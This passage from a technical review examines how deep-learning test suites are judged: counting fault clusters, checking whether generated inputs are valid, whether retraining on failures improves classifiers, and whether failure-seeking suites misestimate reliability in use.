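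Larger suites could receive lower cluster counts. When the researchers raised the budgets to between 500 and 1,000 reviews, DeepGini's failures increased from about 63 to 356 on average, but its clusters fell from 3 to 2.33. The larger selections contain the smaller ones, so the count could not have fallen if the researchers had used a fixed list of clusters. They seem to have grouped each suite's failures afresh. Some of their other counts are impossible, including one of −0.75 clusters and one that gives a suite more clusters than failures.

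Supporters of counting distinct faults have a good reply to much of the criticism. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cluster all the failures in a dataset once and then count how many clusters a suite reaches, so adding tests can't reduce the count. Comparing suites against the same fixed clusters removes most of the noise. Repeating the comparison with a second feature extractor would show whether the ranking of suites depends on the first.

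Sparse failures are harder to count by clustering. In Zhang and colleagues' results, one method's selections for an MNIST network contained 3.25 failures on average and no clusters. An isolated failure adds to the detection rate but not to the cluster count, even though it may be the only sign of a rare and serious fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore describe the number of clusters as a minimum. They also include training failures when forming clusters, which gives rare problems a better chance of appearing more than once. A tester could also count every isolated failure as a separate fault, but this risks including wrong labels and other oddities.

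A network may also have no separable faults to count. Each weight contributes to many answers, and the gains on other clusters are what one would expect if failures had no sharp boundaries between them. Supporters can accept this and still use clusters, since Aghababaeyan and colleagues call them an approximation. Counting clusters is useful for comparing suites if failures in the same cluster tend to respond to the same retraining. The experiments support that, but they don't justify treating 187 clusters as 187 bugs, each with its own repair.

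The retraining check also weakens the opening comparison with ordinary software. A programmer may need only one crash to find a faulty line, but the researchers retrained on 85% of a large cluster and corrected about two thirds of the rest. They didn't expect to correct all of it, partly because the clusters contained too few images for training. More failures from a known cluster can therefore be useful for training, even though they don't raise the fault count. A tester looking for unknown problems should spread the labels over many clusters, but a developer who has already decided which problem to fix may want a hundred failures of the same kind.

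## The case for counting only valid and realistic failures

Counting distinct faults doesn't help much if the failures aren't real. A generated test counts as a failure when the network's answer differs from the tool's expected label, but that label can be wrong, as with the road scenes that DeepXplore and DeepTest turned white. A generator can therefore raise its detection rate without finding any more real errors.

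Suppose a tool generates 100 altered digits and a classifier fails on 80 of them. A manual check finds that 30 of the 80 no longer resemble any digit, which leaves 50 genuine failures. The corrected rate is 50% if the tester divides by all generated tests. If the tester divides only by valid tests, the rate is somewhere between 71% (50/70) and 100% (50/50), because nobody has checked how many of the 20 digits that passed are still readable.

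A tester comparing how efficiently different tools find genuine failures needs the 50% rate. By that measure, a rival tool with 60 failures, all genuine, is better, even though its raw detection rate is 20 points lower. Someone who wants to know how well the classifier handles readable digits needs the failure rate among valid tests, which requires checking whether the passing tests are valid too.

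### What makes a failure genuine

Ordinary software often checks its inputs. For example, a square root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. A network usually has no such check, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if someone who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels, so the picture of the car is invalid for the animal classifier.

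A valid input can still have the wrong label. If a tool alters a 5 until it looks like a 1, the image is a valid digit, but the tool counts a failure when a classifier correctly answers 1. Whether an alteration preserves the label also depends on the task. Turning a dog to face the other way doesn't change its label, but bending the road in a driving scene changes the correct steering angle.

Testers who want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use also need the failing inputs to be realistic. A digitally altered image of a dog can be easy to recognise and still look unlike anything a camera would record. Riccio and Tonella point out that the pixel changes made by many testing tools rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions.

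### Distance limits and safe alterations

The simplest check limits how much a tool can change an image. By default, DeepHunter, which repeatedly alters images, either changes fewer than 2% of the pixels or keeps each change below a fifth of the full range of pixel values. DeepTest discards an image if its average squared difference from the original is too large.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* that pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. In their example, erasing most of a handwritten 1 changes fewer pixels than rotating and rescaling it, but only the rotated and rescaled digit is still a 1.

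Between 41% and 77% of the images that passed the checks of four earlier tools had pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. In one comparison on CIFAR10, removing these images cut DeepHunter's failures from 18,371 to 7,446 and those of the other three tools by 31% to 54%. Some of the removed images might still cause failures if the tester clipped their pixel values to the permitted range, as image software does when saving a file. The raw counts were still unreliable because they included images that an ordinary image file could not store.

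Another approach uses only alterations that should leave the label unchanged, such as slight blur or a small rotation. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) applies these alterations in combination. For example, three alterations with six severity levels each give 216 combinations. The robustness score for a combination is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which is 1 minus the detection rate. Users can also restrict the tests to realistic conditions, for instance by limiting zoom to their camera's range.

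TestifAI runs the tests with one or two alterations and trains a second model to predict the results for three or four. Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in the overall robustness estimate, with 60% to 80% fewer predictions from the network under test. However, the method makes validity harder to check. A road sign that stays readable under mild blur, low contrast or a smaller image size alone might become unreadable under all three. Because TestifAI predicts the result for that combination, the tester could report a failure rate for images that nobody has made or looked at. Generating a few of them for a person to inspect would be a sensible precaution.

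### Generative models as validators

Testers can also compare generated images with the network's training data. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A VAE trained on digits tends to rebuild digits well and other images badly. Their validator rejects an image if the VAE gives it a probability below a cut-off. For MNIST, they chose the cut-off that best separated digits from the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST.

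On average, the validator rejected 42% of the tests that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic, generated for eight digit classifiers. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic. Rejection rates varied widely even within one tool. On MNIST, the validator rejected over 90% of the images that DeepXplore had partly covered with a patch, but fewer than 1% of those to which it had added small blacked-out squares.

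Dola and colleagues then built validity into the search itself. At each step, their version of DeepXplore tries to increase

score(x) = DeepXplore's original goal + λ · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the VAE assigns to image x, and λ sets how much validity matters. The tool keeps an image only if the network fails on it and p(x) is above the cut-off. It produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as the original DeepXplore on MNIST, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the tool is good at producing images the VAE accepts. It does not show whether a person would recognise more of the images.

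Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, argue that testers should consider the data distribution during retraining as well as testing. They reason that a network's ability to handle inputs from outside the distribution it learned is limited and comes with no statistical guarantee. They report that considering the distribution in both testing and retraining outperformed retraining without it by up to 21.5%, though the usual benefit may be much smaller. Berend adds in a later paper, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, that if a tool ignores the distribution, it is hard to judge whether the errors it finds are meaningful.

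### What people saw in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to look at tests from five generators, which they ran on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. From each tool, they collected 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of an image generator. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and changes its shape. Each image started as a picture of a 5 or a pizza, and the network under test had misclassified the altered version.

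The researchers recruited 220 people through an online marketplace. Two people judged each image, either choosing a label or marking the image as not belonging to the task. Each survey contained an easy question to catch careless answers. The researchers discarded an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid.

The results for house numbers from SVHN are the most striking. The last column multiplies the other two, which gives the approximate share of genuine failures:

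| Tool | Valid | Label preserved, among valid images | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

By the tools' own labels, each of these suites had a detection rate of 100%. Sinvad's images mostly looked like real house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5, so the network may have been right about many of them. By the same calculation, genuine failures made up 53% to 99% of the images on MNIST and 50% to 100% on ImageNet. Sinvad did worst on ImageNet, where some of its images were incoherent patchworks that people didn't recognise as real objects.

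The exact percentages are uncertain. The two assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the house numbers, and on ImageNet they agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images. Six of those 10 were valid, so one person's answer could change the result a lot. Starting from a digit other than 5 might also change how often the original label still applies. Still, the difference between 61% and 5% is too large to ignore when all five tools have the same detection rate.

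An earlier human study by the same researchers found that failures generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those for a low-quality one. This makes sense, because a tool usually has to alter an image more before a better network gets it wrong. Invalid tests may therefore make a good network look worse than it is.

### How often automatic validators are wrong

Riccio and Tonella used the human judgements to check Dola and colleagues' validator and SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but sets its cut-off from the training data alone. On average, the validators agreed with people about validity 78% of the time, but agreement was very poor in some cases.

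Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read. DLFuzz adds slight noise to the background, which is completely black in MNIST digits. They had reported that 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests were invalid for three of their MNIST networks, with an average of 42%. People's ability to read the rejected digits suggests that many of those tests were merely unlike the training data, so the average probably overstates how many a person would reject.

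On DeepXplore's digits, the same validator rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Some of DeepXplore's images were almost entirely white or black. Such plain images may be easy for a VAE to reconstruct, which would explain why they passed.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people had rejected. Their 87% accuracy was therefore just the share of images that people had accepted. Riccio and Tonella think that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any image from small details, whether or not the whole makes sense.

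The choice of invalid examples also causes difficulties. Dola and colleagues' validator made few errors when separating digits from clothing, but separating a readable digit from a damaged one is much harder. Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticise the general practice of taking abnormal inputs from a different dataset. They argue that the differences that matter in practice are differences in meaning within a particular context.

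Combining several checks may help. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a framework that represents the main features of the data with a generative model and controls pixel changes with image quality scores. Neither check establishes that the label is still correct.

### DeepWalk and the effect of bad labels on retraining

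Yuan and colleagues tried to generate valid images instead of filtering out invalid ones. A small digit image has 784 pixels, and random values for them nearly always produce noise. If a 1 were just a straight line, its length and angle would be enough to describe it, and changing them within sensible limits would always give another 1. Their tool, DeepWalk, uses an image generator to learn a similar but more complicated numerical description for each class. It finds the numbers that reproduce an existing image, changes them, and turns the result back into an image.

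They keep the classes separate because of a mathematical result about image generators. If one generator draws on a single continuous space to cover K classes with gaps between them, then

α ≤ exp( −(D ÷ 2L) · √(2 · log(K · β)) )

Here α is the share of generated images that are valid, β the share of classes the generator covers, D the smallest distance between two classes, and L a limit on how sharply the generator's output can change. If D ÷ 2L is 1 and the generator covers every class, then with ten classes at most 12% of its images can be valid, and with 1,000 classes at most 2.4%. With one class, the upper bound is 100%.

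A limit of 100% allows every image to be valid but doesn't guarantee that any of them are, so the "provably valid" in the paper's title overstates the result. Yuan and colleagues also have a theorem about discarding images that change sharply when their numbers change slightly, but in practice this step removed fewer than 1% of the images. They relied on the two automatic scores that Harel-Canada and colleagues had used for naturalness, and didn't ask people to check the labels. DeepWalk scored better than four earlier tools on both scores.

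Their retraining experiment gives some indirect evidence about validity. They retrained a ResNet50 network, which had an accuracy of 76.15% on ImageNet, with the failures that each tool had found:

| Tool | Failures found | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, all failures | 19,679 | 83.28% |
| DeepWalk, random sample | 7,000 | 80.75% |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 78.32% |
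| DeepSmart | 3,963 | 72.90% |
| DeepTest | 614 | 72.16% |

DeepSmart found five times as many failures as TensorFuzz, but retraining on them made the network worse. Retraining on TensorFuzz's failures helped nearly as much as retraining on DeepHunter's, though TensorFuzz found only about a tenth as many. The pattern was the same on CIFAR10, but the differences were tiny. Accuracy there was 93.77% before retraining and between 93.24% and 94.07% after, and TensorFuzz's 40 failures were almost as useful as DeepHunter's 2,011.

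Yuan and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses to altered images that no longer match their labels. DeepSmart alters one region at a time, which can break up the object in the picture, and DeepTest can apply several distortions to the same image. Training a network to call an unrecognisable image a dog could well do harm. But the researchers didn't measure how many labels were wrong. Their ImageNet collection had 100,000 images, so DeepTest's 614 failures would be less than 1% of an enlarged training set. It's hard to see how so few bad labels could lower accuracy by four points on their own. Retraining without any new images would have shown how much of the change came from the retraining itself. The comparison is good evidence that a tool's failure count doesn't predict how useful its failures are, but weaker evidence that invalid labels are the reason.

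### Attackers and rare inputs

An attacker can use inputs that are rare or look unnatural. Riccio and Tonella themselves consider small pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to testing ordinary function. Someone testing a system that faces attackers should count unrealistic failures if an attacker could submit those inputs. The expected label still has to match the altered input. If an attacker turns a 5 into a readable 1, a classifier that answers 1 is correct.

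An input that doesn't belong to the task can still be a fair test if the system is supposed to refuse it. A bank, for example, would want its cheque reader to reject a scribble instead of reading it as an amount. The tester then needs an oracle that expects a refusal, because keeping the label of the original digit would make the failure count meaningless.

Filtering by resemblance to the training data can also remove the tests that matter most. If a network learned road signs from summer photographs, a validator may reject a stop sign half covered in snow, although any driver would recognise it. The frequency of such signs matters when estimating the network's overall error rate, but a developer looking for dangerous mistakes needs to keep these tests even if the signs are rare. Some tools look for unusual inputs on purpose. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey,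 describes CIT4DNN, a later tool by Dola and colleagues, as generating diverse and rare inputs.

In the human study, SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 DeepJanus house numbers on which people agreed, including 46 that people could read. Having someone review the rejected tests would be safer than deleting them automatically. The reviewer should also check a sample of the accepted tests, because both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, and about nine in ten of the valid ones had lost their original label.

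## Whether finding more failures produces a better model

The RobOT and CLOVER experiments compared suites containing only failures, so they can't show whether a suite with more failures is better than one with fewer. DeepGini and similar methods rely partly on the idea that more failures are better, because a network has more to learn from inputs it gets wrong than from those it already gets right. Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest test of this idea, because they both counted the failures in each suite and retrained a network on it.

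The experiments used 13 networks in 30 settings, where a setting is one network and one pool of inputs to choose from. The network classifies digits, film reviews or Android apps in 22 settings and predicts steering angles in the other eight. Thirteen of the pools contain only ordinary test data. The other 17 involve a shift, meaning that the inputs differ systematically from the training data, for instance through blur, adversarial changes or, for apps, a later year of release.

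The researchers used each of the 15 selection methods to choose suites of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. The published figures average results over these four sizes, for a mean suite size of 125. The researchers retrained the network with each suite and measured how its accuracy changed on the inputs left in the pool. For digits and reviews, they retrained on the suite plus the original training data. For apps, the reported averages match the results of retraining on the suite alone, which had worked better in a preliminary comparison.

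### How DSA finds failures

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which dates from 2019, treats the outputs of a layer's neurons as a point in space. It compares the point for a new input with the points for the training examples:

DSA(x) = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from x to the nearest training example of the class the network predicts for x, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. Suppose a network classifies an image as a 7, the nearest training 7 is 6 units away, and that 7 is 4 units from the nearest training example of another digit. The score is 6/4 = 1.5. A more typical 7, 1 unit from the same training example, scores 1/4 = 0.25. A high score means that the input fits its predicted class poorly, so the prediction may well be wrong.

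On the classification tasks, DSA found more failures than any other method, averaging 105.11 per suite, a detection rate of about 84%. DeepGini averaged 59.14. Zhang and colleagues attribute DSA's result to its selection of inputs close to the boundary between classes.

DSA's detection rate is surprisingly high for a method that uses no labels. In the pool that included apps from 2019, the network failed on fewer than 4% of the inputs, yet it failed on every app that DSA selected, compared with 37% of those that DeepGini selected. The software could produce such results if it measured distances from an input's true class instead of its predicted class. The paper leaves the implementation details to an online repository, so this is worth checking before using DSA to find failures. It matters less for the question of retraining, because the suites consisted mostly of failures regardless of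 how DSA found them.

### What retraining did

The averages for the 22 classification settings run in nearly the opposite order from the failure counts. The paper doesn't give classification averages for the failures found by the last three methods, but they follow from its tables:

| Method | Failures per 125 tests | Detection rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 84% | −0.28 |
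| DeepGini | 59.1 | 47% | 3.59 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 47% | 3.69 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 13% | 4.31 |
| KMNC | 13.5 | 11% | 4.37 |
| PACE | 13.1 | 10% | 4.15 |

KMNC (k-multisection neuron coverage) is the DeepGauge measure based on sections of each neuron's range. PACE sorts inputs into groups and takes representatives from each. Both found slightly fewer failures than random selection, which averaged 15.6. DSA's suites produced a smaller gain or a larger loss than random ones in at least 20 of the 22 settings.

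The steering networks show a milder version of the same pattern. Plain neuron coverage found the most failures, 66 per suite, and its suites improved the networks by 4.62 points on average. PACE found 36 per suite, but its suites improved the networks by 5.25 points. Almost all of that difference comes from a single pool, in which half the images were adversarial.

DSA's average also depends heavily on a few pools. Without the seven app settings, its average gain would be 3.64 points, compared with 5.17 for KMNC, so the gap would shrink from 4.65 points to about 1.5. (These averages also come from adding up the published results.) The range within DSA's own results is enormous:

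| Pool | Random: failures | Random: change | DSA: failures | DSA: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, half adversarial | 61.25 | 38.34 | 125 | 37.01 |
| Digits, half from another handwriting collection | 9.5 | 5.97 | 119.75 | 5.04 |
| Reviews, half adversarial | 39 | 7.49 | 120.5 | 5.98 |
| Reviews, half corrupted | 34.75 | 6.14 | 120.75 | 3.28 |
| Apps, half from the Drebin collection | 14.25 | 8.81 | 121.5 | 7.42 |
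| Apps, half adversarial | 11 | 5.45 | 124 | −9.21 |
| Apps, half from 2018 | 2.75 | 0.57 | 120 | −23.26 |
| Apps, half from 2019 | 5.25 | 0.76 | 125 | −27.90 |

A suite made up only of failures can be very good training data. DSA's suites raised accuracy on the adversarial digits by 37 points. But random suites did slightly better, though only half their inputs were failures, and KMNC gained 37.42 points with only 15 failures. The network needed to train on some adversarial digits, but whether it had misclassified them seems to have made little difference.

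Small differences in these tables mean very little. With only two classes, DeepGini and entropy should select practically the same suites, but the networks retrained on those suites improved by different amounts. The difference was under half a point in 14 of the 15 two-class settings, while on the Drebin pool the gains were 5.71 points for DeepGini and 3.45 for entropy. The researchers ran DeepGini, entropy and DSA only once.

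KMNC's lead of 0.06 points over geometric diversity therefore does not justify returning to neuron coverage. Dong and colleagues found that CIFAR10 models with higher KMNC coverage tended to have lower CLEVER scores, which suggests lower robustness.

Larger suites didn't help DSA. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one review network and budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels, or 750 on average:

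| Method | Failures | Detection rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 0.3% | −0.10 |
| KMNC | 96 | 13% | −0.18 |
| Random | 109 | 15% | 4.50 |
| Geometric diversity | 114 | 15% | 4.90 |
| Standard deviation | 117 | 16% | 1.43 |
| DeepGini | 356 | 47% | 3.42 |
| DSA | 610 | 81% | −3.43 |

The standard deviation method (STD) looks for inputs whose features vary widely. Four of these methods had detection rates between 13% and 16%, but their effects on accuracy ranged from a small loss to a gain of nearly five points, so the detection rate clearly didn't capture what caused the difference. A low rate is no better as a target, since the suites with almost no failures didn't improve the network.

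The methods' ranking by average gain also changed with suite size. As suites grew from 50 to 200 inputs, STD's average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points and its rank from last to first, while DeepGini, entropy and both coverage methods slipped. DSA found the most failures at every size. A tester could therefore know which method finds the most failures without knowing which method's inputs to use for retraining.

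### Errors that leave the test

The design of the study works against methods that find many failures. Each network is tested on the inputs that the method didn't select, so a failure that goes into the suite is no longer there to be corrected in the test. The largest possible gain is

ceiling = (errors in the pool − failures in the suite) ÷ (inputs in the pool − inputs in the suite)

LeNet-5 misclassifies 132 of the 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits in the pool. DSA's average suite contains about 60 of those errors, which leaves 72 among the other 9,875 images, so accuracy on them can rise by at most 0.73 points. A random suite contains one error on average, so its limit is 1.33 points. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate these limits, which can be worked out from their figures. The reported gains are 0.42 points for DSA's suites and 0.96 for random ones, or 57% and 72% of the possible gain,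 a much smaller relative gap than the raw gains imply.

The gap could disappear if the errors were counted differently. A gain of 0.42 points on 9,875 images is a net reduction of about 41 errors, and a gain of 0.96 points is about 95. If each retrained network also learned the failures in its own suite, DSA's suites would have removed about 101 of the original 132 errors and random ones about 96. Counting images that the network trained on isn't a fair test of learning, but the calculation shows that the choice of test images can determine which method appears better.

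On these digits, the single failure in a random suite can hardly explain how the network learned to correct 95 others. The network probably improved because it trained for longer on its original data, which would have helped with any suite. The comparison can't confirm this because all 15 methods add new inputs. It lacks a control network retrained for the same time with nothing added.

The ceiling explains almost nothing on the app pools. The network gets about 582 of the 16,000 inputs wrong in the pool with apps from 2019, and the ceilings are 2.9 points for DSA and 3.6 for random selection. A lower ceiling can reduce a gain, but it can't cause a loss of 27.90 points. Accuracy on the remaining apps must have fallen from about 97% to 69%, or roughly 4,400 additional errors, after retraining on an average of 125 failures.

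It also doesn't explain the results for film reviews. One network gets about 3,130 of 25,000 reviews wrong, so removing DSA's 123 failures instead of random selection's 21 lowers the ceiling by only 0.4 points. The actual results differed by 3.3 points, as DSA lost 2.45 and random selection gained 0.85. DSA's suites were worse training data in this case, even though the researchers included the original training data.

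### Retraining with and without the original data

A separate test set avoids the problem of shrinking ceilings. In *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) selected retraining inputs from one set and measured accuracy on another. They measured accuracy separately on the original task and on the new data. They used three image datasets and two text datasets, with two networks for each, and retrained 71,280 models.

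The new data were mixtures of ordinary and shifted inputs. For images, the shifts were changes such as rotation or brightness, or attacks with FGSM or PGD. The researchers retrained each network on the selected inputs alone and then on those inputs plus the original training data. With 10% of the new data selected, the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Shifted share of the new data | Original task, selected inputs only | Original task, with original data | New data, selected inputs only | New data, with original data |
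|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −27.4 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 25.9 |
| 50% | −8.1 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| 0% | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

In the first row, a developer who tests only on new data would see retraining on the selected inputs alone come out nearly four points ahead. But the same networks lost 27 points on their original task. Including the original data in retraining almost eliminated that loss while giving up little of the gain, and it produced the better result on the original task in 512 of 550 comparisons.

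The selection method that worked best depended on how much of the data had shifted. Hu and colleagues compared six methods, including CES, which looks for a suite that resembles the whole pool, and MCP, which picks inputs for which the network's top two classes are nearly tied. For images, each row of this table covers 192 comparisons and gives the number of times each method came first. The second column is an estimate from the networks' average accuracy:

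| Shifted share | Share of new inputs that fail | Random | CES | DSA | MCP | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 90 | 47 | 21 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 50% | 37% | 29 | 22 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 23 |
| 10% | 15% | 7 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 71 |

The last row is the best evidence for seeking a high detection rate. When most of the data were ordinary and failures were fairly rare, DeepGini and entropy won nearly three quarters of the comparisons, and random selection hardly ever won. When all the data had shifted, a random suite already consisted mostly of failures, and selecting the most uncertain inputs was usually a mistake. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network then needs a representative sample of the new data. The table doesn't show how many failures each method selected, so the link to detection rate is indirect.

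These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that random selection beat DeepGini even on ordinary digits. The different test sets probably explain much of the disagreement, since removing errors from the test lowers DeepGini's results most when errors are rare. Hu and colleagues also chose up to 1,000 images at a time, while Zhang and colleagues chose at most 200 in their main comparison. In the group's 2023 study, which also tested on separate data, DeepGini's selections again beat random ones. For a network that works well on most of its inputs, finding more failures probably helps, at least when the developer keeps the original data in the training set.

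Hu and colleagues designed distribution-aware test selection (DAT) around this pattern. DAT selects ordinary inputs that the model is uncertain about. For shifted inputs, it draws many random samples and keeps the sample whose mix of predicted classes best matches a reference set. When all the data had shifted, DAT came first in 66 of 192 comparisons across the three image datasets, against 51 for random selection. That lead is modest, and DAT also needs a detector trained to recognise shifted data. In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, DAT gained 4.01 points on average, less than KMNC, geometric diversity or PACE.

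### Repairing one kind of failure

Even a fixed test set only partly shows whether a model has improved if it contains only one kind of failure. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) generated tests for eight networks. They used gradient attacks such as PGD for some tests and tools that search for higher neuron coverage for others, then retrained the networks and attacked them again.

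Retraining on the tests from a coverage tool made a network more robust against that tool, but not against PGD. Adversarial training with PGD protected the network from PGD but didn't repair the failures that the coverage tools had found. A suite of successful PGD images and a suite of failures from a coverage tool both have a detection rate of 100%, but which one produces the better model depends on the failures the developer expects the model to face.

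Coverage tools and gradient attacks change images in different ways, but this can't fully explain why adversarial training doesn't repair the failures that coverage tools find. Coverage tools can rotate or blur an image, and Yan and colleagues found that the tools' changes were usually larger and easier for a person to see. Yang and colleagues repeated and extended that study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They restricted the coverage tools to differentiable changes, which gradient attacks can also make, and adversarial training still didn't repair the failures.

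Yang and colleagues also found that tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining than tests that didn't, and that retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. The gains in RobOT's networks also transferred poorly to tests from coverage tools. When gains don't transfer, it is hard to describe improvement with a single number.

### Why more failures can make a network worse

A suite of failures is a skewed sample of the task. Suppose a malware detector misses 100 malicious apps and never flags a harmless one. A suite of its failures contains only malware, so a network retrained on that suite alone can classify all of it correctly by labeling every app malicious. With two classes, every label in such a suite is also the opposite of the network's current answer. Retraining could therefore teach the network to reverse its correct answers too, since the suite has no examples that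 it already classifies correctly.

This could explain the losses on apps, where the researchers appear to have retrained on the suite alone. It would also explain why DSA's suites didn't damage the digit networks as much, since those networks had ten classes and kept their original training data. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many malicious apps each suite contained, so this explanation is a guess.

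Failures were probably not the whole problem. On the pools with apps from 2018 and 2019, STD's suites contained only about four failures each, or 3%, but retraining on them lowered performance by 14.21 and 13.89 points. Random suites with a similar number of failures produced small gains. STD and DSA both look for unusual inputs, in different ways, and a hundred or so unusual apps may be a poor basis for retraining whether or not the network fails on them.

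Hu and colleagues measured one kind of skew, the variance in the number of inputs selected from each class. A suite of 100 inputs split 30, 30 and 40 among three classes has a variance of about 22, while one split 90, 5 and 5 has a variance of about 1,606. The variance averaged 381 for Entropy's selections, 352 for DeepGini's and 181 for random ones. They think this imbalance hurt the uncertainty methods when most of the data had shifted. But when only 10% had shifted, DeepGini did very well even though its selections were also much less balanced than random ones. Imbalance may matter less when most of the data resembles what the network was trained on and the original training set provides the missing balance.

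Forgetting is a better-supported explanation, at least for the networks that lost 27 points on their original task. Retraining only on new inputs changes weights that the original task depends on, and nothing in the new data corrects for this. But forgetting doesn't fully explain the app results. Averaged over all the methods, retraining on the suites from the 2019 pool lowered accuracy by about 2.2 points without the original data and 3.5 with it. If the networks were only forgetting the older apps, adding those apps back should have made the loss smaller.

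If many of a suite's failures share a cause, the suite could be less useful without making the network worse. DSA's failures on reviews fell into very few clusters. On the 2019 apps, however, they formed 17.5 clusters on average, more than any other method's, and that suite caused the largest loss in the study. A lack of variety can't have caused that loss unless the clusters are a very poor guide to variety.

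Wrong labels are a bigger problem in a suite of failures than in a random one. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 digits have the wrong label and LeNet-5 classifies all 20 correctly. They would make up 15% of its 132 apparent errors, but a random suite of 125 would probably contain none of them. The more accurate the network, the larger the share of its apparent failures that could be labelling mistakes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues estimated how many labels were wrong, though Yuan and colleagues suspected that wrong labels had lowered accuracy in their retraining experiment.

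### An experiment that varies only the detection rate

None of these studies varied the detection rate alone. DSA chose more failures than KMNC, but it also chose different classes and more unusual inputs. A better experiment would start with a large pool of inputs whose labels people had checked. The researcher would run the network on the whole pool to find its failures, then build suites of 200 inputs in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were failures. Every suite would contain the same number of inputs from each class and from each source, such as ordinary and corrupted images, but the researcher would otherwise choose inputs at random.

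The researcher would then retrain each network with the same recipe, including the same proportion of original data and the same number of training steps. One group would train for just as long on the original data alone, to show how much the extra training contributes. The researcher would measure every network on one fixed test set not used in selection, and report the results separately for ordinary inputs, shifted inputs and several kinds of attack. Each suite would need several runs, because DeepGini and entropy once differed by more than two points on what should have been the same inputs.

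If accuracy kept rising as the share of failures in the suite increased to 100%, testers would have good reason to maximise the detection rate. A peak at 50% would suggest that retraining also requires inputs the network already handles correctly. If accuracy didn't change with the share of failures, that would mean earlier differences came from the kinds of input chosen. The result might depend on how the network is retrained, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with and without the original data.

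Even this design couldn't fully isolate the effect of failures, because they tend to be less typical than passes and closer to the boundary between classes. Matching the two groups on those properties as well would make the comparison cleaner, but it would leave only borderline passes and borderline failures. That would exclude the confident errors that a developer may most want to correct.

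## Whether a suite built to fail can show how reliable a model is

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will fail in use. That depends on the operational distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model will actually meet. Let p(x) be the share of those inputs that are x, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) · F(x)

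A suite's detection rate has the same form, except that the share of the suite made up of x replaces p(x). If the tester draws inputs at random from those the model receives in use, the two rates differ only by chance. A tester who looks for failures fills more of the suite with inputs that are likely to fail, so the detection rate is higher than the failure rate in use.

### How large the gap can be

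Zhang and colleagues measured this gap in the same experiments in which they retrained the networks. They treated the accuracy on each selected suite as an estimate of the accuracy on the whole pool. The averages for classification were:

| Selection method | Detection rate | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 1.97 |
| Geometric diversity | 13% | 2.19 |
| Entropy | 47% | 35.51 |
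| DeepGini | 47% | 35.87 |
| DSA | 84% | 73.07 |

The last column mostly follows from the one before it. The networks failed on roughly 12% of the inputs in the pools, so a suite with a detection rate of 84% must misestimate accuracy by about 72 points. This scoring necessarily gives a large estimation error to any method that is good at finding failures.

Methods that try to select inputs resembling the pool avoid that problem, but they still did worse than random selection. The published averages imply errors of about 3.3 points for CES and 3.6 for PACE. Both methods compare inputs by the output of one hidden layer, and Hu and colleagues found that they beat random selection only when someone picked the right layer by hand.

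### Why a falling rate can mislead

Suppose a classifier will receive 10,000 inputs in use. It fails on 150 (15%) of the 1,000 inputs it is uncertain about and on about 50 (0.56%) of the other 9,000. Its failure rate in use is therefore 2%, but a tester who labels only the uncertain inputs would measure 15%.

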